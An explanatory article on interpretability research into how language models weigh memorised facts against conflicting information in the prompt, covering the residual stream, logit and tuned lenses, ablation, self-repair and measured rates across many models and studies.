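# How memorised knowledge builds up inside language models and overrides what the context says

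## What does it mean for memory to override context inside a language model?

A language model is a program that continues text. Training on a very large body of writing leaves many facts in its weights, the fixed numbers that make up the model, and researchers call these facts parametric knowledge, or simply memory. The model also works from whatever text the user has put in front of it, the context. Most of the time the two agree. Sometimes they clash:

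> The capital of France is Rome. Q: What is the capital of France? A:

*Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict* (Jin, Cao and colleagues, 2024) bases its experiments on prompts of this form. "Paris" is the memorised answer, which the model gives when no context contradicts it, and "Rome" is the context answer. If the model prints "Paris", memory has overridden context.

Whether memory should override context depends on the purpose. *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) points out that a model trained before the 2026 World Cup final must rely on the prompt for the fact that Argentina are no longer champions, but that people also want models to withstand false statements planted in a prompt. The output shows only which answer the model gave. It is harder to establish how a model that was given "Rome" in the prompt came to answer "Paris", and the popular account combines several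 claims, some of which can be true without the others.

### The residual stream and the preference margin

A model cuts its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token position a vector, a list of numbers. According to Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, the list runs to hundreds of numbers in small models and can reach tens of thousands in large ones. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, and each layer does two things. First its attention heads copy information from earlier positions into the current one. Then its feed-forward layer processes each position by itself. (Many researchers regard the feed-forward layers as the main store of facts.)

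Neither part replaces the vector. Each adds its output to what was already there, and the running total is the residual stream. Ma, Zhang and Nie (2026), in *CoRect*, write the update as

$$h_l = h_{l-1} + a_l + u_l$$

where $h_l$ is the residual stream after layer $l$, $a_l$ is what the attention heads of that layer add, and $u_l$ is what the feed-forward layer adds. Unrolling the equation gives a final vector that is just the starting vector plus every $a$ and every $u$ along the way. Nothing drops out by itself. As Elhage and colleagues put it, information stays in the stream unless a later layer actively deletes it, which a layer can do by writing the negative of what it finds. They saw hints that some heads and some feed-forward neurons do this.

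The model predicts the next token from the vector at the answer position, the last token of the prompt. "Rome" appears many tokens earlier, and only attention can carry it to the answer position, because a feed-forward layer processes each position separately. *More Than Memory* (2026) describes the sequence in long prompts: attention gathers evidence from the context into the residual stream, the feed-forward layer transforms the result and writes back to the same stream, and later layers work from the altered version. "Paris", the memorised answer, can arrive by more than one route. A feed-forward layer could supply it directly at the answer position, or could supply it earlier, at the token "France", for an attention head to copy across, so attention heads can also contribute to the memorised answer.

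After the last layer, $L$, the model rescales the vector (normalisation) and multiplies it by a matrix, the unembedding, that has one row for every token in the vocabulary:

$$z = W_U \, \mathrm{norm}(h_L)$$

The entries of $z$ are the logits, one score per token, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities. The logit lens applies the same last step to a middle layer's vector to see which token scores highest at that layer.

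The preference margin is the score of the context answer minus the score of the memorised one:

$$m = z_{\text{Rome}} - z_{\text{Paris}} = \log P(\text{Rome}) - \log P(\text{Paris})$$

The second equality holds because the softmax divides both probabilities by the same total, which cancels. A positive margin means the context's answer is more probable than the memorised one. Fouilhé and colleagues use this sign convention when they track the margin through the layers. Paraselli, Hua and Pavlick (2026), in *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress*, subtract in the opposite order, so their figures need a change of sign before comparison.

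The difference between two logits is more useful here than the probability of "Paris" because some components raise every city name at once, and subtracting removes their effect. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) adds a more technical reason. The residual stream is a sum, and the logit difference is a mostly linear function of it, so each component's addition to the stream is also an addition to the difference. Probabilities can't be broken down into separate contributions this way.

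### An invented example

The numbers in this table are made up. They follow the margin at the answer position, starting from zero.

| Stage | Added to the margin | Margin so far | Rome : Paris |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention, up to the middle layers | +3.0 | +3.0 | 95 : 5 |
| One late attention head | −1.5 | +1.5 | 82 : 18 |
| Late feed-forward layers | −2.0 | −0.5 | 38 : 62 |

The last column splits the probability between just the two answers, with Rome's share given by $1/(1+e^{-m})$. The context's answer is well ahead in the middle of the network, but the memorised answer is ahead at the end, by about 62% to 38%.

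Suppose an experimenter removes only the late feed-forward contribution. The margin ends at +1.5 and the model outputs "Rome", so the feed-forward layers seem responsible for the memorised answer. A second experimenter removes only the late head. The margin ends at +1.0 and the model again outputs "Rome", so the head seems responsible. The memorised answer required both components, so a paper that tests only one of them will give a one-sided account.

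The effects of removing components from a real network are less predictable than the table suggests, because each removal also changes what every later layer receives. The components' contributions in one run of the model add up, but the effects of removing them may not. Li, Chen and Tong (2025) found this in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* when they tried to restore memorised answers against persuasive false passages. Without intervention, the model gave the target answer a probability of 0.03. Intervening on the single most helpful component raised that to 0.12, and intervening on the top three raised it to 0.24. Intervening on the top ten raised it to only 0.14, although each of the ten had helped when tested separately.

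Elhage and colleagues show that, apart from some fixed linear steps, the final normalisation multiplies the whole vector by a single number that depends on the vector's size. Suppose the later layers add a great deal of material unrelated to either city, and the vector doubles in size. The +3.0 from the middle layers then counts for only +1.5 at the output, even though no component has written anything against "Rome". This dilution shrinks a lead but cannot reverse it, because multiplying both scores by the same positive number leaves them in the same order.

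The margin also doesn't show whether the feed-forward layers promoted the memorised answer or suppressed the one from the context. Suppose that after the late head, "Rome" has a logit of 11.5 and "Paris" has 10.0. The feed-forward layers could raise "Paris" to 12.0 and leave "Rome" unchanged, or they could write against "Rome", lowering it to 9.5, and leave "Paris" unchanged. The final margin is −0.5 in both cases. But if a third token, "Milan", has a logit of 10.5, the model prints "Paris" under promotion and "Milan" under suppression.

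Fouilhé and colleagues report that their models sometimes produced a third answer. Paraselli and colleagues checked separately whether shifts in their margin merely reflected drift towards unrelated outputs, and found little such drift. The distinction also matters for measurement in other areas. *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching*, a 2025 paper on multiple-choice questions, scores each component by the change in the correct option's logit relative to the average change over all four options, because some components help the correct option only by lowering its rivals' logits.

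### What the conflicting text looks like

Researchers have tested memory against context with three quite different kinds of material, and results from one kind may not hold for another.

The oldest method is substitution. Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) were the first to treat the problem formally, in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*. They took a question and a passage containing its answer, then replaced every mention of the answer in the passage with another name. In their example, the altered passage has the United States declaring war on Taiwan in April 1917. When asked whom the country fought in the First World War, the model still answers Germany. The France prompt is a one-line version of the same method.

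Substitution gives good control, since only the name changes. In longer passages, it also leaves behind details that fit the original name. *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) shows a doctored sentence that makes London the capital of the USA and then mentions the Washington Monument. A model that answers "Washington" may be using the rest of the sentence as much as its memory.

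Xie and colleagues therefore had ChatGPT write coherent false passages from scratch. One passage states that Néma, actually a town in Mauritania, is the capital of the Kingdom of France, and cites a royal palace and an official government website as evidence. To test whether each model's memorised answers were stable, they also showed the model its own recalled background on a question as if it were outside evidence, and dropped the question if the answer changed. On one of their two datasets, the answer changed in 2.3% of cases for Llama2-70B and 16.6% for Vicuna-33B, so some memorised answers are not very stable even before the model sees conflicting evidence.

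Parts of the network appear to play different roles when the conflicting context is a coherent passage rather than a one-line substitution. Li and colleagues tested both kinds of prompt, along with prompts containing no conflict, by zeroing the attention block, the feed-forward layer or both in each layer of a Gemma model. With no conflict, almost any removal made the memorised answer less likely. With a coherent false passage, almost any removal made it more likely, and with a one-line substitution the effects went both ways. Across the 26 layers, only six attention blocks and one feed-forward layer consistently favoured context, meaning that removing them made the memorised answer more likely in all three conditions. It is therefore risky to call something "a memory component" based on one kind of prompt.

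The remaining material is real documents that are right where the model's memory is wrong, as can happen in retrieval-augmented generation, where a system looks up documents and adds them to the prompt. In *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents*, Kortukov, Rubinstein and colleagues (2024) first asked models questions without any context. They kept the wrong answers that the document contradicted, then asked those questions again with the document in the prompt. In one example, a model answers that Nikola Tesla contracted malaria in 1873, but the correct answer, given in the document, is cholera.

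Relying on memory prevents an error on the France prompt but causes one on the Tesla prompt. The two memories probably also differ in strength. The training text repeats the fact about "Paris" very often, while "malaria" may be little more than a guess.

### Late override as four claims

The common explanation for why memory overrides context is that the context answer leads in the middle layers and the late layers then replace it. *ReDeEP* (Sun, Zang and colleagues, 2024) gives an influential version for retrieved documents, in which late feed-forward layers add too much parametric knowledge to the residual stream, while the model fails to use or retain what its copying heads, which carry tokens forward from the context, should have contributed. Ma and colleagues call a similar picture "parametric suppression".

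Later work has applied the idea rather loosely. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) cites the two faults that Sun and colleagues identified to explain why models abandon a correct memorised answer when an irrelevant passage precedes the question, which is close to the opposite of what Sun and colleagues studied.

Late override is easier to test as four separate claims:

1. The context answer is present at the answer position in the middle layers, and ahead of the memorised one.
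2. Late components, whether heads or feed-forward layers, push the margin towards memory.
3. The context answer's own signal loses strength before the output, by suppression or by dilution.
4. These late components cause the final answer, so that without them the model would have given the context answer.

Ma and colleagues offer the most direct evidence that the context answer leads early. Using the logit lens on 500 conflict cases, they found 282 in which the correct answer, the one in the document, ranked first in at least one layer but ultimately lost. In 154 of these it fell in rank after the middle layers, and in 128 it stayed ahead until the final step. The other 218 cases did not show this pattern, and Ma and colleagues allow that some of the changes in rank may be legitimate reasoning steps. Fouilhé and colleagues averaged the margin between the two answers over 500 capital-city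 prompts per condition and found that the answers separate decisively only in the second half of the network. The two results fit together poorly, but they don't strictly contradict each other, because early leads in opposite directions can cancel out in an average.

Even a large late push towards memory does not necessarily decide the answer. If the margin already favours memory at −1.0 in the middle layers, a further −2.0 does not change which answer wins. Paraselli and colleagues argue for something like this in models that handle both text and images. On their account, the outcome depends on whether attention to the context holds back the recall of stored facts during early processing at the entity's tokens. Memory can also win without the context answer weakening, since "Paris" can overtake "Rome" even if the score for "Rome" stays the same.

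Jin and colleagues agree that the conflict is decided late in the network, but they attribute it to attention heads instead of feed-forward layers. In GPT-2 XL, an older model with 1,200 attention heads, disabling late feed-forward layers had little or no effect on the prediction. The conflict was between late heads that recall the memorised answer and late heads that retrieve the answer in the context. Jin and colleagues used one-line substitutions about capital cities. In two other papers, Sun and colleagues and Ma and colleagues, who attribute the overriding to feed-forward layers, tested newer models and mainly used documents that were right where the model was wrong. These differences alone may explain some of the disagreement over which components override the context.

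## How often does the memorised answer win?

In the simplest kind of conflict, the memorised answer wins about a quarter of the time on average. Fouilhé and colleagues measured this in 31 models by putting a single false sentence before a question, as in the France prompt. The rates varied very widely, and some were low for reasons other than the model following the context.

The experiment extends a test of world capitals from *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models* (Yu, Merullo and Pavlick, 2023). The models come from two older families, GPT-2 and Pythia, and two newer ones, Qwen3 and Ministral-3. They range from 124 million to 32 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Each model wrote up to ten tokens, and a program searched that text for the true answer and the false one.

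| Relation | Prompts | Memorised answer wins | Correlation with model size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official language | 193 | 58% | +0.43 |
| World capital | 47,299 | 30% | +0.48 |
| Athlete's sport | 532 | 22% | +0.80 |
| Book's author | 500 | 18% | +0.81 |
| Company headquarters | 500 | 7% | +0.77 |
| Company founder | 203 | 7% | +0.81 |
| All six | | 24% | +0.53 |

The last column is the rank correlation between model size and how often the model gave the memorised answer. A value of +1 would mean that every larger model gave it more often than every smaller one. The overall 24% matches the unweighted average of the six relations, so the 193 prompts about languages count for as much as the 47,299 about capitals. A different choice of relations would have given a different overall figure.

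Larger models rely on memory more, but post-training (the further training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant) has no consistent effect. Averaged over the relations, it lowered the rate of memorised answers by 13 percentage points in Qwen3. In Ministral-3, it raised the rate by 21 points in the Instruct versions and lowered it by 5 in the Reasoning versions. Some changes on single relations were much larger. On book authors, the rate fell by 60 points in Qwen3-8B and rose by 62 in Ministral-3-8B Instruct. These figures may not apply to normal use of the assistants, because all the models received the same raw text without chat formatting and the ten-token limit left the reasoning models no room to reason.

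### Facts the model never stored

A model that rarely gives the memorised answer may know the fact but follow the context anyway, or it may have no memorised answer to give. To separate these cases, Fouilhé and colleagues asked the models for the same facts without the false sentence. On book authors, the GPT-2 models and the Pythia models up to 2.8 billion parameters got 0% right. These models look perfectly faithful to the context on that relation only because they had no memorised answers to compete with it.

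As a rough approximation:

$$P(\text{memory wins}) = P(\text{fact stored}) \times P(\text{memory wins} \mid \text{fact stored})$$

Two models can give the memorised answer on the same share of prompts even though one is far more likely to override the context when it has stored the fact. For example, two hypothetical models might each give the memorised answer on 7% of prompts, but the first has stored 70% of the facts and the second only 10%. On prompts where the model has stored the fact, the first gives the memorised answer 10% of the time and the second 70%.

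Recall without conflict rose from 13% in the smallest Pythia model to 53% in the largest, so part of the correlation with size must come from larger models knowing more. Capitals and official languages give a cleaner test, because models above about 1.4 billion parameters recalled at least 85% of them. The correlation with size is weaker for these two relations but still positive, and the memorised answer won most often on them.

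How often a fact appears in training might matter for a similar reason. Pythia-12B gave the memorised capital on 11% of prompts about the rarest tenth of countries and 75% of prompts about the most frequently mentioned tenth. Seventeen of the 31 models showed a clear trend like this, but the largest Qwen3 models did not. A floor effect could partly explain this for Qwen3-14B, which gave the memorised answer on at most 2.4% of prompts in any tenth. It can't be the whole explanation, because the base version gave memorised answers on 21% to 32% of prompts in every tenth and showed no upward trend either. Fouilhé and colleagues suggest that Qwen3, which reportedly trained on 36 trillion tokens against Pythia's 300 billion, may store facts about even rare countries firmly. They also note that their frequency measure, which comes from general word counts, may not match Qwen3's private training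 data.

According to the keynote *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026), the most consistent sign that a model would resist the context was that the fact was disputed or changed over time, so frequency may also be the wrong predictor. This is unfortunate, because changing facts are a major reason to give a model documents.

### Small changes to the prompt

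The wording of the question matters more than almost anything else in these experiments. Qwen3-14B never gave the memorised capital when the question used the standard "Q: ... A:" form. With the same false sentence in front, it preferred the memorised capital 95% of the time when the prompt ended with "Of course, the capital of France is". Results from one wording therefore don't show whether the model generally follows the context or its memorised knowledge. Fouilhé and colleagues give the maximum difference between wordings as 80 percentage points in their abstract and 95 in the body. The smaller figure appears to come from a test on Pythia alone and the larger one from the test on all 31 models.

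Replacing the bare false sentence with a fluent passage of about 120 tokens made every model follow the context more often. The median gain was 19 percentage points, and the largest was in Qwen3-Base-8B, which rose from 39% to 97%. With the passage, 27 of the 31 models gave the context answer at least 90% of the time. The main exceptions were the Ministral-3 Instruct models, at 71% to 76%. Stating the false sentence twice also worked, and brought every Pythia model to between 85% and 97%.

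Some other effects are harder to explain as a judgement about evidence. When Fouilhé and colleagues inserted 128 tokens about plant cells between the false sentence and the question, Pythia-2.8B chose the false capital 93% of the time, up from 29%. When they moved the same filler to the front, so that the false sentence came right before the question, the rate was only 41%. Outside Pythia, the filler had no consistent effect, and in one Ministral-3 model it lowered the rate by 39 percentage points.

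They also changed "is" to "is not" in the false sentence. The smallest Pythia model still preferred the named city 97% of the time, even though the prompt now stated that it was not the capital. The largest model's rate dropped from 51% to 9%. So a small model that seems to follow the context may be doing little more than copying a city name that appeared recently.

Fouilhé and colleagues found that the two answers separate late, in the second half of the network, in all the model families. These include GPT-2, where memory won just 6% of the time over the six relations. Late separation is therefore not by itself a sign of late override, because it also appears in models that usually give the context's answer.

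### Do stronger models follow the context?

When the context is a single false sentence, recent commercial models almost always follow it. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* reports rates of 99% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 98% for both GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. If the model had given its own answer earlier in the conversation, the rate fell to 85% for Claude and 84% for GPT-5.5. But the five models in that experiment knew only 40% to 62% of the answers to begin with, so the problem of unstored facts applies here too.

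Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, used only questions that all five of their models answered correctly at least 80% of the time. For each of 86 questions in psychology, economics and health, an AI system wrote a document arguing for a plausible wrong answer. One document recommends draining the chest cavity of a patient with a stab wound, when the correct step is to draw fluid from around the heart. The models mostly adopted the document's answer, although GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 kept their own more often than the rest. This is much better evidence of deference than a low rate of memorised answers on obscure facts, because the models had shown that they usually knew the correct answers. The models resisted best on FaithEval, an existing benchmark with openly absurd claims. Only about a third of responses mentioned any conflict.

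Results are more mixed in a similar test with tools. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026) measures how often faulty tool output displaced a model's correct answer, counting only questions the model had got right without the tool in at least two of three attempts. For search tools, the rate averaged 56% across 14 models at one level of corruption and 7% at another.

Wadhwa, Seetharaman and colleagues (2024), in *From RAGs to rich parameters*, examined activity inside the network for signs that models rely on context. They gave Llama-2 7B and Phi-2 factual prompts such as "The Space Needle is located in the city of", with or without a passage that contained the answer once. In one test, they corrupted the input, restored the original output of individual feed-forward layers, and measured how much of the correct answer's probability this recovered. Restoring the output at the last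 token of the subject's name ("Needle" in this example) recovered about 0.2 without the passage and 0.04 with it. In another test, they blocked the final token's attention to the subject in the question, which lowered the answer's probability by less than 5%. Blocking its attention to the answer word in the passage lowered the probability by 20% in Llama-2 and 25% in Phi-2.

Wadhwa and colleagues conclude that models take a shortcut through the context and make minimal use of memory. However, their passages always contained the correct answer, so the experiments didn't test a conflict between context and memory. In the restoration test, they also corrupted the passage as well as the subject when the passage was present, so the damage was greater and repairing one spot could be expected to help less. The attention results support the shortcut more directly, but they don't show which answer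 the model would give if the context and memory disagreed.

### Evidence for stubborn memory

Models fall back on memory even when explicitly told not to. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) told models to answer from the passage alone. GPT-5.2 still scored about 31 points lower when an implausible passage contradicted its memory than when the passage agreed with it. One implausible claim was that a dance party made the grooves on Mars's moon Phobos. When they told GPT-5.2 to use only its own knowledge instead, its accuracy fell from 89% with an agreeing passage to 72% with an implausible contradiction and 34% with a plausible one. A general tendency towards one source can't explain these results, because the model relied on the wrong source under both instructions.

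*Three Regimes* found that models followed instructions much better when the material was simpler. When given a single false sentence and told to use their own knowledge, GPT-5.5 and Claude followed the sentence only 6% and 8% of the time, but DeepSeek V3 followed it 71% of the time. A single sentence is probably easier to ignore than a plausible passage.

Memorised knowledge can also override a document when a model is summarising it rather than answering a question. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) includes summaries in which GPT-4o stated the exact opposite of a document's claim, although the prompt told it to report only what the document stated. The summaries had no disclaimer, so a reader who saw only the summary could not have noticed the error.

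Much of the disagreement between studies seems to come from the material they use. *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?* (Lou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested one model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on several conflict datasets and kept only the items that the model answered correctly without the conflicting text.

| Dataset | What the prompt contains | Memorised answer only | Context answer only |
|---|---|---|---|
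| ParaConflict | A fluent passage supporting a false answer | 16% | 82% |
| NQ-Swap | A passage with the answer's name replaced | 34% | 49% |
| CounterFact | A short false statement | 36% | 61% |
| MacNoise | An altered retrieved passage | 46% | 27% |
| MemoTrap | An instruction to end a familiar phrase in an unfamiliar way | 67% | 30% |

The remaining responses contained both answers or neither. The rate of memorised answers varies fourfold, even though the model is the same and it knew every item. MemoTrap is less comparable because it tests familiar phrases rather than facts. The rate also depends on the amount of evidence. When Lou and colleagues raised the number of conflicting passages on NQ-Swap from one to eight, it fell from 34% to 17%.

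According to *Three Regimes*, Longpre and colleagues found that models kept the memorised answer about 47% of the time, while Xie and colleagues found that they followed the context about 96% of the time. *Three Regimes* attributes the gap to telltale details left in a passage when its answer is swapped for another. It did not test this explanation directly, but Fouilhé and colleagues found a gain from fluent passages in all 31 models, which is consistent with it.

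### Studying only the failures

To study how memory overrides context, a researcher can collect examples by keeping only the prompts on which memory won. Memory then wins in 100% of the dataset, whatever its rate was before filtering.

Studying only the prompts where the memorised answer wins can hide why it wins. Suppose (with invented numbers) that the late layers shift the preference margin by −2 on each of 100 prompts. On 76 of them, the context answer leads by +3 in the middle layers, so it ends at +1 and wins. On the other 24, it leads by only +1, so it ends at −1 and loses. Someone who studied only those 24 would correctly find that the context answer always led in the middle layers, that the late layers always pushed against it, and that removing the late push always restored it. But the late layers pushed just as hard on the 76 prompts where the context answer won. The 24 differ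 in their weaker middle-layer lead, which researchers can discover only by comparing the failures with the successes.

The 282 cases from Ma and colleagues include only those in which the document's answer led in at least one layer and lost at the end. They show that an early lead can be overridden, but to know whether it usually is, we would also need the number of cases in which the document's answer led early and went on to win.

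Selection can also favour the context. Lou and colleagues looked for a direction in the residual stream that controls the choice between memory and context, using only items where the model knew the fact and then adopted the false answer. Studies like that of Kortukov and colleagues keep only facts that the model gets wrong, where its memory may be weaker. *Three Regimes* has some evidence on this. When a prompt reminded Llama 4 Maverick of its earlier answer and then contradicted it, the model switched on 83% of the items it had originally got wrong and 57% of those it had got right. The other four models showed no significant difference.

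### When memory and context agree

All the rates so far come from prompts where the context contradicts the model's memory, because the output shows which source the model used only when the two disagree. In ordinary use they mostly agree. A model that answers "Paris" after reading that Paris is the capital of France may have read the answer or recalled it, and the output is the same in both cases. In *The Attribution Blind Spot*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) address this problem by trying to find a trace of memory in the residual stream.

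The researchers ran nine models with and without a passage and recorded how far the vector at the last token moved, layer by layer, along a chosen direction. A simple classifier used those movements to predict whether the passage had probably been in the training data. The passages came from Wikipedia, half from before March 2017 and half from after February 2018. The classifier's AUC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen training passage above a randomly chosen new one, ranged from 0.71 to 0.95, where 0.5 is guessing. The best methods that use only the probability of the passage's text scored 0.55 to 0.60.

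The old and new passages differ in date as well as exposure, so the classifier may partly be detecting recent subject matter. The result held when Yu, Xing and colleagues matched the passages more closely by topic, which makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out. On another dataset, MIMIR, the method did no better than chance (0.48 to 0.55). They attribute this to training and non-training texts that come from different domains. That explanation is hard to reconcile with their AUC of 0.84 to 0.97 on BookMIA, where by their own description the split also follows domain.

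Even a perfect classifier of this kind would show only that the model had seen the passage before. The model could still have read the answer from the prompt, and Yu, Xing and colleagues say their method cannot determine whether a particular answer came from memory or the prompt.

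## How can two competing answers be followed through the layers?

Researchers can follow competing answers such as "Rome" and "Paris" through a model by reading the values it computes, or by changing a value during the run and checking whether the answer changes. Reading the values shows where an answer can be detected, but the values there may not affect the output. Changing a value tests its influence directly, but also disturbs the rest of the network.

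### Reading a score at every layer

The residual stream is a running total, so the final scores depend on the vector after layer $l$ plus everything the later layers add to it:

$$z = W_U\,\mathrm{norm}\Big(h_l + \sum_{j>l}(a_j + u_j)\Big)$$

The logit lens simply leaves out the sum:

$$z^{(l)} = W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h_l)$$

On the France prompt, a researcher saves the vector at the answer position after each layer, applies the second formula, and subtracts the score of "Paris" from that of "Rome" to get the preference margin at that layer. A margin of +3 after layer 15 means that the model would favour "Rome" over "Paris" if it stopped there, but the later layers may not use the information in this form. *PatchLens* (2026), a paper on adapting these tools for non-experts, adds that information the model relies on may never appear among the top-scoring tokens.

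The lens is least reliable in early layers, which may store information in a form the unembedding can't read. Suppose the residual stream held only two numbers, and the unembedding took the first as the margin and ignored the second. At layer 5, attention writes the evidence for "Rome" into the second number, giving (0, 3). At layer 20, a feed-forward layer moves it to the first, giving (3, 0). The lens shows a margin of 0 through layer 19 and +3 from layer 20, so the evidence for "Rome" seems to arrive 15 layers later than it did.

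Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues found in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) that the logit lens works reasonably well for GPT-2 but badly for several other models. For BLOOM and OPT-125M, its top prediction in more than half the layers was often just the input token. For GPT-Neo-2.7B, it favoured some words over others whatever the text. They measured this bias by comparing the lens's average predictions with those of the final layer, and found a difference of 4 or 5 bits in most layers. By the same measure, the outputs of a small Pythia model and one 75 times its size differ by 0.0068 bits.

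A bias like this could produce an early lead for "Rome" that has nothing to do with the prompt. One way to check is to swap the cities' roles in a second prompt, which calls Paris the capital of Italy and then asks for the capital of Italy. "Paris" is now the context answer, so a fixed bias towards "Rome" raises the margin on one prompt, lowers it equally on the other, and cancels in the average. Ma and colleagues used the logit lens to count their 282 early leads, so the leads are only as reliable as the lens's readings in those layers.

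The tuned lens is Belrose and colleagues' remedy. It applies a correction, learned separately for each layer, before the usual last step:

$$z^{(l)}_{\text{tuned}} = W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(A_l h_l + b_l)$$

The matrix $A_l$ converts the layer's way of storing information into the final layer's, and $b_l$ represents what later layers add on average. The researchers train only $A_l$ and $b_l$, using ordinary text, so that the lens's predictions match the model's final ones as closely as possible. In the two-number example, the matrix for layer 5 could learn to read the second number. The tuned lens had much less bias, and the directions in the residual stream that most affected its predictions also tended to strongly affect the model's output.

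The training target causes a problem for studying conflicts, though, because the tuned lens learns to predict the model's final output. If some early sign of a false sentence reliably predicts that the model will end on "Paris", the lens could show "Paris" ahead before any layer has promoted it, hiding a real early lead for "Rome". The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) makes the general point that the learned corrections may obscure intermediate steps and give predictions that resemble the final output. The risk is probably modest for a lens trained on ordinary text, which rarely contains false statements about capitals, but it would be much greater for a lens trained on conflict prompts.

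The choice of lens matters for some results but not others. In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025), common words dominated the top predictions of early layers under the tuned lens but were a minority under the logit lens. The paper attributes this difference to a fault in the logit lens, after checking that training the tuned lens had not created the pattern. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) repeated one of its analyses with both lenses on 100 prompts and found no important difference, although it trained the tuned lens only once.

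### Splitting the final margin among components

Direct logit attribution starts from the end of the network. If component $c$ adds the vector $o_c$ at the answer position, then, apart from some fixed linear steps, the final margin is

$$m = \frac{1}{s}\sum_c (w_{\text{Rome}} - w_{\text{Paris}})\cdot o_c$$

where $w_{\text{Rome}}$ and $w_{\text{Paris}}$ are the two cities' rows in the unembedding matrix and $s$ is the size by which the final normalisation divides the vector. Each term is one component's contribution. The invented France example, with −1.5 from a late head and −2.0 from late feed-forward layers, was a split of this kind.

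Ortu, Jin and colleagues applied a version of this method in *Competition of Mechanisms* (2024), using prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". They found that the last attention block of GPT-2 small contributed about −0.8 to the margin, which favours the memorised answer, "Apple".

A negative contribution shows that a component writes towards the memorised answer, but not why it does so. Suppose an early head writes nothing about either city but marks the first sentence as unreliable, and a late feed-forward layer reads the mark and adds −2.0. Direct logit attribution gives the head zero and the feed-forward layer the whole −2.0, even though the layer would not have added it without the head. According to *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026), the method gets worse with distance from the output, so studies that rely on it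 tend to find only late components. This is a serious problem when testing whether late layers are responsible.

### Probes, features and graphs

A linear probe is a small classifier trained on the residual stream, usually with a separate probe for each layer. It computes $\sigma(w\cdot h_l + b)$, the probability that a property is present, such as "the prompt names Rome". High accuracy on new prompts shows that the layer contains the information in an easily readable form.

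Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026), in *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, used probes and the logit lens to follow a conflict between worked examples through the layers. Their prompts gave sums with the operator hidden, such as "8 ? 6 = 14", and one example followed a different operator from the rest. The probes detected both operators from the early-to-middle layers on. The logit lens gave almost no probability to either until late in the network, where both rose together. Jiao and colleagues take this as evidence that the model first encodes the conflict and then resolves it. But they trained each probe to detect whether an operator appeared anywhere in the examples. A positive result therefore shows that the model encodes the odd example's operator, but the model may not be treating that operator as a candidate answer.

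A probe can also find information that the model does not use. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) reports that probes recovered the direction of cause and effect with at least 94% accuracy in models that confidently gave wrong yes/no answers to the same questions. When the models could choose between options A and B, they were almost always right. On the France prompt, a probe might find "Rome" at the answer position in every layer while the model answers "Paris". To learn whether the information affects the answer, the researcher would have to erase the direction that the probe reads and see whether the margin changes.

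Sparse features divide the residual stream more finely. A second network, called a sparse autoencoder, learns to rebuild each vector by combining a few directions from a large dictionary. Each direction is a feature, which researchers label by looking at the texts that activate it. An attribution graph then estimates how strongly each active feature influences later features and the output. It could show "France" and "capital" features leading to "Paris", and a separate route from the false sentence to "Rome". Because the rebuilt vectors are approximate and the labels are guesses, the graph is best treated as a hypothesis to test with interventions.

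### Removing a component

In an ablation, the experimenter overwrites a component's output during the run and lets all later layers recompute. The replacement can be zero, the component's average output over many prompts, or its output on a different prompt. If the model normally answers "Paris" but answers "Rome" when a late layer is ablated, that layer helped "Paris" win on this prompt. The layer may not store the fact itself, since it could be amplifying a preference from earlier layers.

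Zero is also not a neutral value. Suppose a neuron's activation is 6 when the prompt names "Rome" and 2 when it names "Paris". To remove the difference between the cities, the experimenter should set it to 4, the midpoint. Ahmad and colleagues put replacement values on a scale where +1 is the original value, 0 the midpoint and −1 the value from the opposite prompt. If the original prompt names "Rome", setting this neuron to zero corresponds to −2, so an experimenter trying to remove the "Rome" signal instead adds a "Paris" signal twice as strong as the one the "Paris" prompt produces.

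Ablation can also make an important component look unimportant, because later components compensate for it, an effect known as self-repair. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) observed this in factual recall, where ablating one attention layer caused another to partly compensate. *How to use and interpret activation patching* puts the compensation they found at about 70%.

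In the invented France example, removing a late head that contributed −1.5 raised the margin from −0.5 to +1.0, and the model switched to "Rome". If the late feed-forward layers compensate for 70% of the change, the margin rises by only 0.45, to −0.05. The model still answers "Paris", and an experimenter who looks only at the answer concludes that the head played no part. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found in several models that the amount of self-repair differs between heads, so there is no standard correction for it.

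Much of the detailed evidence comes from GPT-2 small and one task, in which the model must complete "Anna and Tom went out. Tom gave a book to" with "Anna". Three "name mover" heads do most of the copying. When they are removed, later parts of the model partly compensate, which is called self-repair. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of this self-repair to two later heads that normally make the copied name less likely. These heads suppress the name less when the name movers are not copying it.

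Ahmad and colleagues argue that self-repair in general works this way. They studied true/false judgements in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, where one or two neurons carried just over half of the total effect on the verdict. They turned this signal down by steps and measured what each later unit contributed:

$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

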